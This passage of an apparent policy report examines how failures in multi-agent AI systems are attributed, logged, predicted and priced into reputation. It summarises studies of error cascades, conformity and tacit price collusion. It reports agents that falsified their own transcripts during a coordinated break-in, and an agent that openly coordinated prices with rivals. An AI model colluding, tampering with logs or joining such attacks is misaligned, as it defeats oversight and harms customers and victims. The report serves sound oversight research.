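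TraceElephant assigns blame to the step at which failure became inevitable. A mistake is still recoverable if an agent whose job is to catch it has yet to act. For example, when an agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to notice two steps later, Chen and colleagues blame the verifier. By the same reasoning, the checker is to blame in version A.

Other tests don't look for a single culprit. *DCFA* (2026) mentions TRAIL, which records every error in a log.

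| Rule | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When: earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run | Planner | Nobody |
| TraceElephant: point at which failure became inevitable | Checker | Planner |
| TRAIL: every error | Planner and checker | Planner and payer |

In version B, correcting only one of the two mistakes would not have saved the money, so no step satisfies the Who&When rule. Under TraceElephant's rule, the planner is at fault, assuming it acted first, because there was no checker to catch the wrong number.

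A method that always agreed with one set of labels would therefore get version A wrong under the other. The difference matters even more if operators use the labels to decide which agents to penalise. The Who&When rule blames the agent that made the original mistake, so a checker that approves everything can keep a clean record. Under TraceElephant's rule, a careless planner can avoid blame as long as a checker works after it. An operator should want to know about both agents, which is a good reason to record every error, or to divide the loss between the agents as the Shapley value does.

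LongRCA Bench adds the rule that an instruction is the origin of a failure if it already contains the error and the agent that receives it simply carries it out. The receiver is to blame only for its own errors. This seems fair to a payer that had no way to check the account number, but too lenient on one that could see the company had never paid that account before. Burgess's promise theory takes nearly the opposite position, since it holds the receiver responsible for accepting what it was sent.

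TraceElephant's rule is closest to the way courts judge negligence, but it works only if someone assigned an agent to catch the mistake. Such an assignment is unlikely when agents from different companies interact in a market.

### How far people agree

It is unreasonable to expect software to identify the agent that caused a failure if experts can't agree on which agent it was. How much experts agree varies greatly with the question they are asked.

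TraceElephant's annotators agreed fairly well before they discussed their answers. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. In LongRCA Bench, whose logs are far longer, pairs of annotators chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, the two choices were more than 20 steps apart. Compared with that level of human agreement, a method that finds the exact step 30% of the time is closer to human performance than it first appears.

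In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement. They asked three experts to read 289 logs and flag every step that helped cause the failure. All three flagged the same step in only 16.2% of cases, and 56.1% of the flagged steps were flagged by just one expert. One reason is that the experts had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. An expert who thinks an agent should search the web first will blame it for starting with code, but another expert may not.

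In and colleagues conclude that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that earlier tests made language models look worse than they are by accepting only one. They asked each model several times and compared its ranking of suspicious steps with the experts' ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1 on the long logs, against 0.13 for a random ranking. In and colleagues are right that a single label can be too strict, but a ranking earns partial credit, so a good score does not show that a model can pick out one culprit. The experts also had no common rule, which was bound to produce some of their disagreement.

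People agree much more when the choices are broad and clearly defined. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) reports agreement of 0.929, on a similar scale, when annotators sorted failures in software tasks into a fixed set of categories. The best automated system, which could run the code, reached 0.833. Sorting failures into categories is easier than finding one step among 156, but it is often enough to show an engineer whether the agent or the task needs attention.

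A short list of possible causes can also be useful. On 126 natural failures, Duan and colleagues' program ranked the step that caused the failure first 37% of the time and among its top three 78% of the time. Three random guesses would have included that step 35% of the time. An engineer can check three steps in a few minutes and lose little if two of them did not cause the failure. The same list would be a poor basis for a penalty, since at least two of the three steps would be wrong.

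Most of these tests also assume that agents take turns and that a failure means a wrong result on a task. The attack on Hugging Face fits neither assumption, because many agents acted at the same time and harmed an outsider. Investigators could match most messages to the agents that sent them, but that did not settle who caused the break-in.

### Records that make tracing possible

The most useful precaution an operator can take to make failures easier to trace is probably to record each handover from one agent to another, including exactly what the receiving agent saw. When Chen and colleagues removed only the inputs from the TraceElephant logs, step accuracy fell from 30% to 19%. Removing only the description of the system and its agents lowered it to 23%.

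Zhang and colleagues also tested the value of handovers. Their method looks up the instruction an agent was following to check whether it already contained the error. Without those instructions, step accuracy fell from 28.0% to 24.5%. A difference that small could be due to chance, but only some of the logs contained explicit handovers.

Even a full log may leave out the agent's reasoning. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) points out that users cannot see the reasoning of many commercial models, so the cause of a failure may lie in a part of the run that only the developer can read. If a planner misread a number while reasoning, the log may show only the wrong number it passed on.

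The record must also identify the right agent. Some of the July attackers signed their messages to prevent impersonation, but a signature shows only that the sender held a particular secret key. If all the copies of a planner share one key, the signature cannot show which copy sent the message. If an agent steals another's key, the signature points to the wrong agent. Each running agent therefore needs its own key, which it cannot lend or copy, and the operator needs a record of which agent held each key and when. The technical standards that Blycha and colleagues describe do not require all of this.

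Agents must not be able to rewrite the log either, since some of the July attackers falsified parts of their own transcripts. A safer design keeps the log outside the systems they control. Chen and colleagues used a separate program that sat between the agents and their language model and copied every request and reply, so the agents didn't have to report anything themselves. An operator could do the same in everyday work, but would also need records from the bank, the email system and any other system the agents can use.

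The operator can make later changes to the log detectable by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the code in the next entry no longer matches. The operator could still rewrite the log and recalculate all the codes, so someone else should hold a copy of the latest code.

The law so far requires much less than this. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act says that high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but a team of agents that pays invoices would probably fall outside it. Neither article requires a record of every message between agents, which an investigator would need most.

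### What a court would have to work with

Someone who sues over harm by a group of agents is in a much weaker position than the operator to trace the failure. Chen and colleagues designed TraceElephant for developers who can see everything their agents do, but a victim often sees only a payment, an email or an intrusion. Most victims will never have even a log of every agent's output, and with only that log the method identified the wrong agent 46% of the time.

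An English court asks what is more likely than not, and a method that names the right agent 66% of the time may not meet that standard in a particular case. The 66% is an average over many failures, and the method's answer in any one case may be nearly certain to be right or little better than a guess. A judge would want to know how often the method is wrong about systems like the one in dispute. Tests on a single operator's research assistants are weak evidence of its error rate on agents of fifty companies trading with one another. The judge would also have to choose a rule for assigning blame, since the same log can support blaming the planner or the checker.

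Courts can put some pressure on companies to produce better evidence. Under the EU's revised product liability directive, a judge can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and can presume that its product was defective if it doesn't. This power is less useful against a company that never kept logs. The English principle of treating a victim's evidence generously, which Mandagere describes, may help in that case. Both rules help the victim win against the company without identifying the agent that failed.

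## Whether the agents' separate records predict what the group does

If the agents' separate records predicted what they do together, an operator could prevent failures by vetting each agent in advance and would have much less need to trace failures afterward.

Suppose three agents check each invoice and decide by majority vote, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1% of invoices and exactly two are wrong on 2.7%, so the group is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the agents are copies that always err together, the group is wrong 10% of the time.

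The group could also be wrong more often than any of its agents. If each pair of agents erred together on a different 5% of the invoices, each agent would still be wrong on 10% of them, but the group would be wrong on 15%. If no two agents erred on the same invoice, the group would never be wrong. So the same three records are consistent with any group error rate from 0 to 15%.

The records don't show which invoices each agent got wrong. An operator that gave all three agents the same 1,000 invoices and compared their mistakes could estimate the group's error rate without running the group. Some group failures that look unpredictable could have been foreseen with a test like this.

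### Errors that agents share

Agents that run on different models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

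Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An operator that replaces three mediocre agents with three excellent ones will get fewer errors, but the new agents' errors will probably overlap more.

The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed their top-ranked quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of that 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, so the models' shared errors cannot explain the whole difference.

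The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. It does not show how often two models are wrong on the same question, which is what matters when agents vote yes or no on an invoice. An operator would have to measure that on its own invoices.

### Errors that agents pass on

In a team, one agent can build on another's mistake. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget throughout. By its measure, teams whose agents worked separately and then pooled their answers amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator that checked the work. The agents that worked separately exchanged no messages, so they did not mislead one another. Their mistakes reached the final answer because no agent caught them.

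The task mattered as much as the team's structure. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team with an orchestrator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

*From Spark to Fire* models the spread of errors much as epidemiologists model a disease. An agent that reads a mistaken message may adopt the mistake and may later drop it. According to *From Spark to Fire* (2026), an error spreads at first if

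β × ρ > δ

where β is how readily an agent adopts an error, δ is how readily it drops one, and ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads every other, ρ is the number of agents minus one. Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. In a group of three, β × ρ is 0.2 and the error dies out. In a group of five it is 0.4 and the error spreads, although the agents are identical.

The model closely matched how errors spread in four team layouts. But the researchers had fitted it to observed cascades, which is easier than predicting a new cascade from tests of the separate agents.

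### Conventions and majorities

Groups can also develop preferences that their members do not seem to have. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each game, two agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its last five games and did not know that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds.

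Any letter would have worked equally well, but some won much more often than others. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet copies favoured particular letters, even though the copies showed no significant preference in their first game.

A simpler game with two letters, M and Q, showed where the bias came from. After one particular history of games, an agent picked M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout that history, an unbiased agent would have picked Q 85% of the time, but this one picked Q only 45% of the time. The individual agents were biased, but only once they had played some games, so testing a fresh agent could not reveal the bias.

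In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured what a model would choose for every possible memory, then used the results to predict group behavior by simulating groups of any size. The simulations closely matched groups of real agents. In large enough groups, the outcome became almost completely predictable, and groups that reached agreement always agreed on the same word.

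Smaller groups sometimes behaved differently from larger ones. When copies of Llama 3.1 had to coordinate on "straight" or "gay", each copy initially preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

This method works because the game is simple. With two words and a memory of five games, an agent can have only 1,024 different full memories. For an agent that has spent a week reading a company's email, there could be far too many possible memories to test.

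Agents may also follow a majority towards a view they would not choose themselves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from gun control to cats and dogs. They repeatedly picked one of 50 agents, showed it which opinion each of the others supported and asked it to choose. For almost every model and pair, the chance that it chose the first opinion was close to

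½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, h is the model's own leaning towards the first opinion, and β is now how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. If the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. But if 94% of the group supports the second opinion, an agent chooses the first only 6% of the time, so the second opinion keeps its majority. When β is 2, a group can stay stuck on the second opinion if h is below about 0.27.

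By this calculation, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested the theory by starting groups with 95% of the agents holding the opinion the model leaned against. The theory correctly distinguished the pairs on which groups stayed with that opinion from those on which they recovered.

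"Misaligned" here means only that the group supports an opinion its members tend to oppose, which may do no harm. The agents also had no information except one another's opinions, and the researchers turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting in models that had it. An agent that can read the invoice may be harder to sway.

In *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025), the answers agents gave alone were usually a good guide to their group's answers. The study gave six models 90 moral questions, first alone and then in groups of six that discussed each question for four rounds. In groups of copies of one model, the effect size was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 in 10 of 12 comparisons. The paper concludes that answers from isolated agents do not reliably predict a group's answers, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Most of the differences were statistically significant,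 but with thousands of answers even a tiny difference can be significant, and six answers from the same discussion are not independent.

Groups that mixed different models were harder to predict. On questions about harming some people to help others, the effect reached 0.42.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices high without agreeing to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents set the prices of competing products for 300 periods. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit but did not tell it to cooperate. Each agent could see both prices and its own sales, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

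The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. GPT-4 agents charged more than the competitive price under both. Their prices were higher with the instructions that repeated the importance of profit than with those that mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, it set substantially higher prices.

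The result also held for a much newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, whereas competition would have produced a price of 1.47 and a monopolist selling both products would have charged 1.92.

Testing one agent alone would have been falsely reassuring. As the only seller in a market, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three runs, which is what its owner would want. But the same skill hurts customers when two competing sellers both have it.

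Agents can also collude openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 report by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses. In the report, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to rival agents that they all charge the same prices, and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

But tacit collusion is fragile. Keppo, Li and colleagues varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), using agents based mainly on the DeepSeek-R1 model.

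| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its competitor's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The main findings also held for GPT-5 mini, and telling the agents to avoid collusion affected their behaviour. Judging by these results, tacit collusion is a greater danger with two or three sellers than with fifty. If fifty companies' agents push up a price together, they may be using the same data source or making the same mistake.

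Economists could have predicted much of this, because standard theory implies that collusion is harder when sellers are impatient, cannot see one another's prices or have many competitors. The surprise was how readily general-purpose language models colluded without being trained to.

### Mistakes that are nobody's job to catch

Version B of the invoice case has no checker, so even if the planner and the payer each had an excellent record, nobody would catch a rare mistake by either of them.

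Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 1,642 runs of seven systems and identified 14 kinds of failure. These came from the design of the system, agents working at cross purposes or poor checking of the result. Redesigning a team while keeping the same model improved results by up to 15.6%, so at least some of the failures came from how people had organised the agents. The experiments used models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and newer ones may need less help to work together.

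*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of agents that made forecasts in stages. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the team gave a confident probability anyway. The lack of a checker can be seen in a team's design without running the team. The paper concludes that predicting a team's most likely kind of failure from its design alone "appears feasible", although its evidence is a handful of cases.

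Such gaps are harder to spot when the agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can itself make the group's results worse. Appointing a team lead is one solution, but a group that forms on its own may not have a lead.

### When the members' records are enough

Individual records are still useful. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams did better on average when their members ran on more capable models, whatever the team's structure. This gives an operator reason to choose the better of two planners.

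The same researchers built a statistical model that picked the best team structure for 87% of the configurations it had not seen. It was much worse at predicting how well a team would do, explaining only about 37% of the variation in performance. Some of its inputs, such as how much a team amplified errors, can only be measured by running the team. This is good evidence that groups behave in regular ways, but weaker evidence that their members' records are enough to predict what a group will do.

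Better models may also make some groups unnecessary. When one agent could already solve more than about 45% of a task's problems, adding others tended to make the results worse. A company that can give the whole job to one reliable agent avoids failures between agents, but it loses the independent check that other agents could provide.

Better models may not make groups safer. *Position* (2026) reports that groups of large models reached nearly total consensus and corrected very few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. De Marzo and colleagues also found that more advanced models follow the majority more closely. But GPT-5 mini was vulnerable on about half as many opinion pairs as the Gemini model, so the pattern has exceptions. Operators cannot assume that upgrading the models will make an untested group safer.

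### Unpredictable or only untested

Fairly simple tests would have revealed most of the failures in these experiments, and several of those tests require only one agent at a time.

| Kind of failure | A test that could reveal it | Newest model in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Give every agent the same cases and compare their mistakes | Models from 2025 or earlier |
| Errors passed on | Give an agent another agent's mistake and see whether it catches it | Models from 2025 or earlier |
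| Biased conventions | Test one agent with many different memories | Alibaba's QwQ-32B |
| Following a majority | Show one agent a made-up majority | GPT-5 mini |
| Tacit collusion | Let two pricing agents compete | GPT-5.2 |
| Gaps between roles | Plant an error in the full team and see who catches it | Claude 3.7 |

None of these experiments used the most capable models available in December 2026. The pricing result is the most likely to still hold, because it persisted through two years of progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

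Such a test is easier to design after someone has discovered the failure. Before July 2026, an operator could have tested its agents for all six problems without looking for a message board where hundreds of them planned a break-in.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every possible input and still be unsafe together, so testing each agent separately cannot guarantee that the pair is safe. The proof uses two families of numbered agents. No agent ever requests a dangerous program alone, but an agent from one family and an agent from the other will request one together if their numbers match. The proof does not establish how common such pairs are.

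A test of the pair could reveal the danger, because mathematically a group is a bigger agent. But in the cases where the paper shows that observation can establish whether the danger exists, the number of steps needed may rise from N for one agent to Nⁿ for n agents. If one agent requires 1,000 steps, a group of three could require a billion.

Conversely, a failure in a group does not prove that the group caused it. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of groups of AI agents that audits 44 evaluations, warns against assuming that it does. Investigators should also run a single agent on the same task. If the planner misreads the same account number when it works alone, the operator could have found the fault by testing the planner.

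### How to test a whole group

Operators now get fairly consistent advice to test their agents together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling the agents as they will actually run and letting them interact for many rounds in a controlled environment. Checking the group's answers to questions is usually not enough, because failures that arise from interaction often take time to develop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy agents to test how they interact even if each has passed its own safety evaluation.

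An operator should test a group at its real size and from several starting points, because one successful run proves little. On one question about gender, groups of Gemma agents that started evenly split always moved towards the opinion the model favoured. They stayed with the other opinion only if a large enough majority held it at the start. A test of four Llama agents would have missed the reversal that appeared in groups of six.

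It should also repeat the test many times, because a failure that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

### What an operator should have foreseen

These results weaken the defence that nobody could have foreseen a group failure because every agent had passed its tests. By late 2026, researchers had published many examples of agents failing together, and guidance for operators recommended testing for such failures. An operator that runs a team of agents but tests them only individually will usually have ignored a known risk.

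In version A of the invoice case, suppose the bookkeeping firm tests the planner and the checker on separate sets of invoices, and each gets one in twenty wrong. If their errors are independent, about one payment in 400 will go wrong. If both misread the same blurred invoices, as many as one in twenty could go wrong. The firm could find out whether the errors overlap by running the same invoices through both agents, probably in an afternoon. If it never did, it should not be able to defend itself by pointing to their separate records.

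But the failure to test matters only if a reasonable test would probably have revealed the problem. If the agents fail together once in 10,000 runs, even a careful operator might have missed the problem, and the victim may be unable to show that the lack of testing caused the loss. A court should also expect more testing from a company whose agents can move $90,000 than from one whose agents book meeting rooms.

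An operator is harder to blame for not testing its agent with other companies' agents, because it usually cannot borrow them and may not know which ones its agent will meet. But it can test its agent against copies of itself and against agents built on other popular models. This is a reasonable substitute, since most widely used agents depend on a few model families. A seller that has never let its pricing agent compete against a copy has skipped an easy test. No seller alone could reproduce a market of fifty companies' agents, but whoever runs the marketplace might be able to.

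## Whether reputation should attach to the agent, the model, the team or the operator

No operator can test its agents with every group they might join, so companies will often have to rely on how agents behaved in earlier work. A record of that work can help companies predict what an agent will do next. It can also deter bad behaviour, because whoever benefits from a good record wants to keep it. Whether the record should attach to the agent, the model, the team or the operator may depend on which of these purposes it serves.

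### What a reputation needs

A reputation works only if the name on the record lasts, the reports are mostly honest, and whoever controls the behaviour loses something when the record gets worse.

Reputation is harder to attach to an AI agent because its operator can end it after a bad job and start an identical one under a new name, at almost no cost. The operator can also keep the name and change the model behind it. Customers cannot recognise an agent by its behaviour either, because the same instruction can produce very different actions on two occasions, as the survey *AI Identity* (2026) points out.

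One operator can easily fake reports by running a thousand agents that praise one another. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists other tricks that would work just as well in a market for agents, such as giving competitors unfairly bad reviews, or building a good reputation and then exploiting it.

An agent that will stop running tonight has no future business to lose from a bad reputation. Its operator usually does, but the agent's behavior puts that business at risk only if customers can tell who operates the agent.

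### Cheating and starting again

Suppose an agent earns $10 for an honest job and could earn $60 by cheating a customer once. After it cheats, its operator gives it a new name. Customers pay an unfamiliar agent $3 less per job until they trust it.

Cheating brings in $50 more than an honest job, and starting again under a new name costs $3 per job until customers trust the newcomer. If that takes 10 jobs, the new name costs $30, so cheating pays. Honesty pays better only if the newcomer period lasts at least 17 jobs, which cost $51.

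Every honest newcomer also loses that $51. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that this waste is hard to avoid. In their model, players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free. If names were permanent, players could punish whoever cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone would cooperate. When names are free, a cheater can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer.

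The players could all stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then one accident would ruin the whole society. It is safer for newcomers to "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes. The dues use up a fraction of the benefits of full cooperation equal to

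α / (2 − α)

where α is the share of players who leave each round. If 1% leave, the loss is about 0.5%. If 25% leave, it is about 14%. Dues would therefore be a much heavier burden on agents that run for an afternoon than on people who trade for years.

A newcomer can also avoid the dues by faking a track record. When one actor controls many identities, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack, a term from a paper by John Douceur. In the example, the operator could invent 17 customers who each report a good job. Cheating would be profitable if each fake report cost less than about $2.94.

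A good record can even make cheating more tempting. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out that a good record attracts more and larger jobs, so a trusted agent has more to steal as well as more to lose. They consider adding a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats, like the bond Tomašev and colleagues propose. In the example, a $30 deposit would cut the necessary newcomer period to seven jobs ($30 plus $21 is $51), but deposits also make honest work more expensive.

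Friedman and Resnick found a similar problem with entry fees, which can shut out poorer players and still be too small to deter rich ones. They preferred that an intermediary certify one pseudonym per person in each market. With the right encryption, the intermediary would not learn which pseudonym belonged to whom, but someone who cheated still could not get a second one in the same market.

For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to a person or company, since nothing limits the number of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends at most one root credential per person, with every agent visibly tied to the person behind it. If a hundred agents endorse a seller and all trace back to the seller's owner, a rating system can ignore their endorsements. Some people would presumably rent out their credentials, but renting one is slower and more expensive than creating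 another agent.

### Four places to keep the record

| Record attached to | What it predicts best | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Work that depends on its own memory, instructions and tools | Rename it, or change the software behind its name |
| A model | Flaws shared by every agent that runs on it | Claim to use a good model and run a cheaper one |
| A team | Failures that arise between its members | Swap members and keep the name |
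| An operator | How carefully it chooses, tests and supervises agents | Trade through a new company, or hide a bad team among good ones |

A single agent rarely lasts long enough to provide much evidence of its reliability. An agent that gets 10% of its jobs wrong still has a 12% chance of completing its first 20 without an error. Copying makes the record harder to interpret. A new copy with the same memory and instructions will behave much like the original, so it is reasonable to let it inherit the record. This is much less reasonable after the two have spent a month reading different companies' email, because their memories are no longer the same.

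A model's record builds up quickly because thousands of agents contribute to it. If a model tends to misread blurred invoices, customers of many operators will soon notice. But the record shows little about whether a particular operator lets its payment agent send $90,000 without approval, and a bad record also hurts operators who use the model carefully.

Only a team's own record directly measures how well its members work together. The separate records of the three agents that vote on invoices showed only that the group's error rate was between 0 and 15%. A team record covering a thousand invoices would narrow that range considerably, and the customer would not need to know how the agents' errors overlap.

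The operator has the most to lose, because it has money, customers and a name that outlasts its agents. But its overall failure rate can hide unreliable agents. If 50 of an operator's 1,000 agents fail on 20% of their jobs and the rest fail on 1%, the overall rate is still below 2%.

A customer who wants to predict the next job should therefore look first at the team, but a bad record deters mainly the operator.

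### Newcomers who inherit a bad name

Customers often know a group's reputation better than its members' records. *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, a 1993 working paper by the economist Jean Tirole, models a group in which some members are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who behave well only if it benefits them. In the model, customers see each member's past imperfectly, so they also judge members by the group.

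Suppose a group has 50 honest members, 10 cheats and 40 opportunists, and customers find out about half of the members who cheat. If the opportunists behave well, 90 of the 95 members with clean records (95%) will behave well. If the opportunists cheat, only 50 of the 75 members with clean records (67%) are honest. A customer who wants to be 80% sure before handing over valuable work will accept a clean record in the first situation and reject it in the second. Opportunists in the second situation therefore have little reason to keep their records clean, so widespread cheating can last as easily as good behavior.

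One bad period can be enough to give a group a lasting bad reputation. In Tirole's model, all the members cheat during a brief period of unusual temptation, and those with spoiled records keep cheating. Newcomers face suspicion for so long that honesty is not worthwhile, so the opportunists among them cheat too. Customers still distrust the group after everyone who cheated in the first period has left. This happens only under certain conditions, one of which is that the group replaces its members slowly. Under those conditions, a short crackdown may fail because it ends before customers trust the group again.

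Tirole also applies the theory to a firm whose customers see only the average quality of its products. After a period of lax management, the firm may be able to recover only by dismissing all its workers, including the honest ones. That would ruin many companies, but an operator can replace a whole team of agents in minutes.

Replacing the agents helps only if the new ones behave differently. Tirole assumes each new worker comes from a pool of honest and dishonest people, but another copy of the same model with the same instructions will probably behave as the old one did. Customers also have to believe the operator made the change.

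The theory also assumes that members want future work, which is more plausible for operators in a marketplace than for agents in a team. If several sellers' agents cheat on one platform, customers may distrust every seller on it, including honest ones that join later. Inside a team, an operator with full logs can judge each agent directly, so it has much less need to rely on the group's reputation.

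### Good names for sale

A good name can also be sold. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name. When customers cannot see changes of ownership, firms buy and sell names, and some bad firms buy good names.

Such a sale is easy to hide when the agent is software, because the owner can hand over a password or sell the company that holds it. An operator can also deceive customers without a sale, by replacing the expensive model behind a trusted agent with a cheap one.

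People about to leave a market have little reason to do their last few jobs well, but letting them sell their names can give them one. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Tadelis in which the chance to sell a name privately has this effect. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), a name's price rises after a success and falls after a failure. Showing customers every sale may therefore be better than banning sales.

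### Paying a team for a joint result

Sometimes customers can see only what a team produces together. Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no rule for dividing all of such a team's earnings, and no more, among its members can make every member work efficiently. Working efficiently means doing extra work whenever it benefits the team more than it burdens the member.

Suppose three firms each supply one agent to a team. Thorough work by any one agent costs its firm $4 and raises the team's earnings by $9, so all three should do it. To keep a firm from skipping the work to save $4, its payment must fall by at least $4 when earnings fall by $9. But nobody can tell which firm skipped the work, so all three payments must fall by at least that much. The cuts then total at least $12, but the team has only $9 less to share.

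With two firms, the payments would have to fall by only $8, so a rule could work. This exception does not arise in Holmström's theorem, which covers work that can vary by tiny amounts. Border (2004), in his lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*, explains that at the efficient level the last bit of work costs about as much as it earns, so even with two members, payments would have to fall by twice the lost earnings.

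The solution is to stop dividing all of the team's money among its members. Border describes a rule that pays each member a fixed amount if the team reaches its target. If the team falls short, the members get nothing and someone outside the team keeps the money. A marketplace could play that role, but it would profit when the teams it was supposed to judge failed.

How far the theorem applies to AI agents depends on who runs them. A team under one operator avoids the problem because the operator receives all the earnings and pays all the computing bills. The problem arises when several operators contribute agents, since each can save money by using a cheaper model or checking less.

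Better logs can also help, because the theorem assumes that people see only the joint result. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a rule that divides exactly what the team earns can nearly always work if there are enough separate measures of output. By its formula, two measures are enough for three agents that each choose only how hard to work. An invoice team might count the errors that reach the checker and those that get past it.

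Reputation has an advantage over money here because a reputational penalty does not have to be split among the firms. When the team fails, a rating system can lower all three firms' ratings by as much as it would lower one firm's. But this also penalizes the careful firms, which may then refuse to join teams with strangers.

### Schemes for identifying agents

These records are useful only if customers know whose record they are reading. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, meaning one user's history of interaction with it. The paper compares this identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which links the plane to its incidents and repairs. A follow-up, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), adds that an ID could carry safety certificates and help someone stop the particular agent that is causing harm, but warns that IDs could be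 stolen.

The task is harder for agents than for aircraft, because an agent can be copied a thousand times overnight, and the program behind its name is easier to change in secret than a plane's engines. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) tries to prevent such changes by making the exact program part of the identity, and it checks the operator's identity biometrically. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes an identity card that lists the developer, the software, the operator and the setting in which the agent works. Signing messages, as some of the July agents did, is much weaker evidence of identity, since an agent can always start using a new key.

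Knowing an agent's identity does not show how reliable it is, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates an agent's identity and authority from the evidence of its reliability. A bank might know which company sent an agent, and what the company allows it to do, without knowing how often it makes mistakes.

Most of these schemes are still proposals or prototypes. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded that it was too early to say whether they would work on a large scale.

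### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It became available on Ethereum in January 2026 and already has many users. One of its registries gives each agent an identity, another collects reviews, and a third is for independent checks of agents' work.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no sign that the third registry was in use.

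| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

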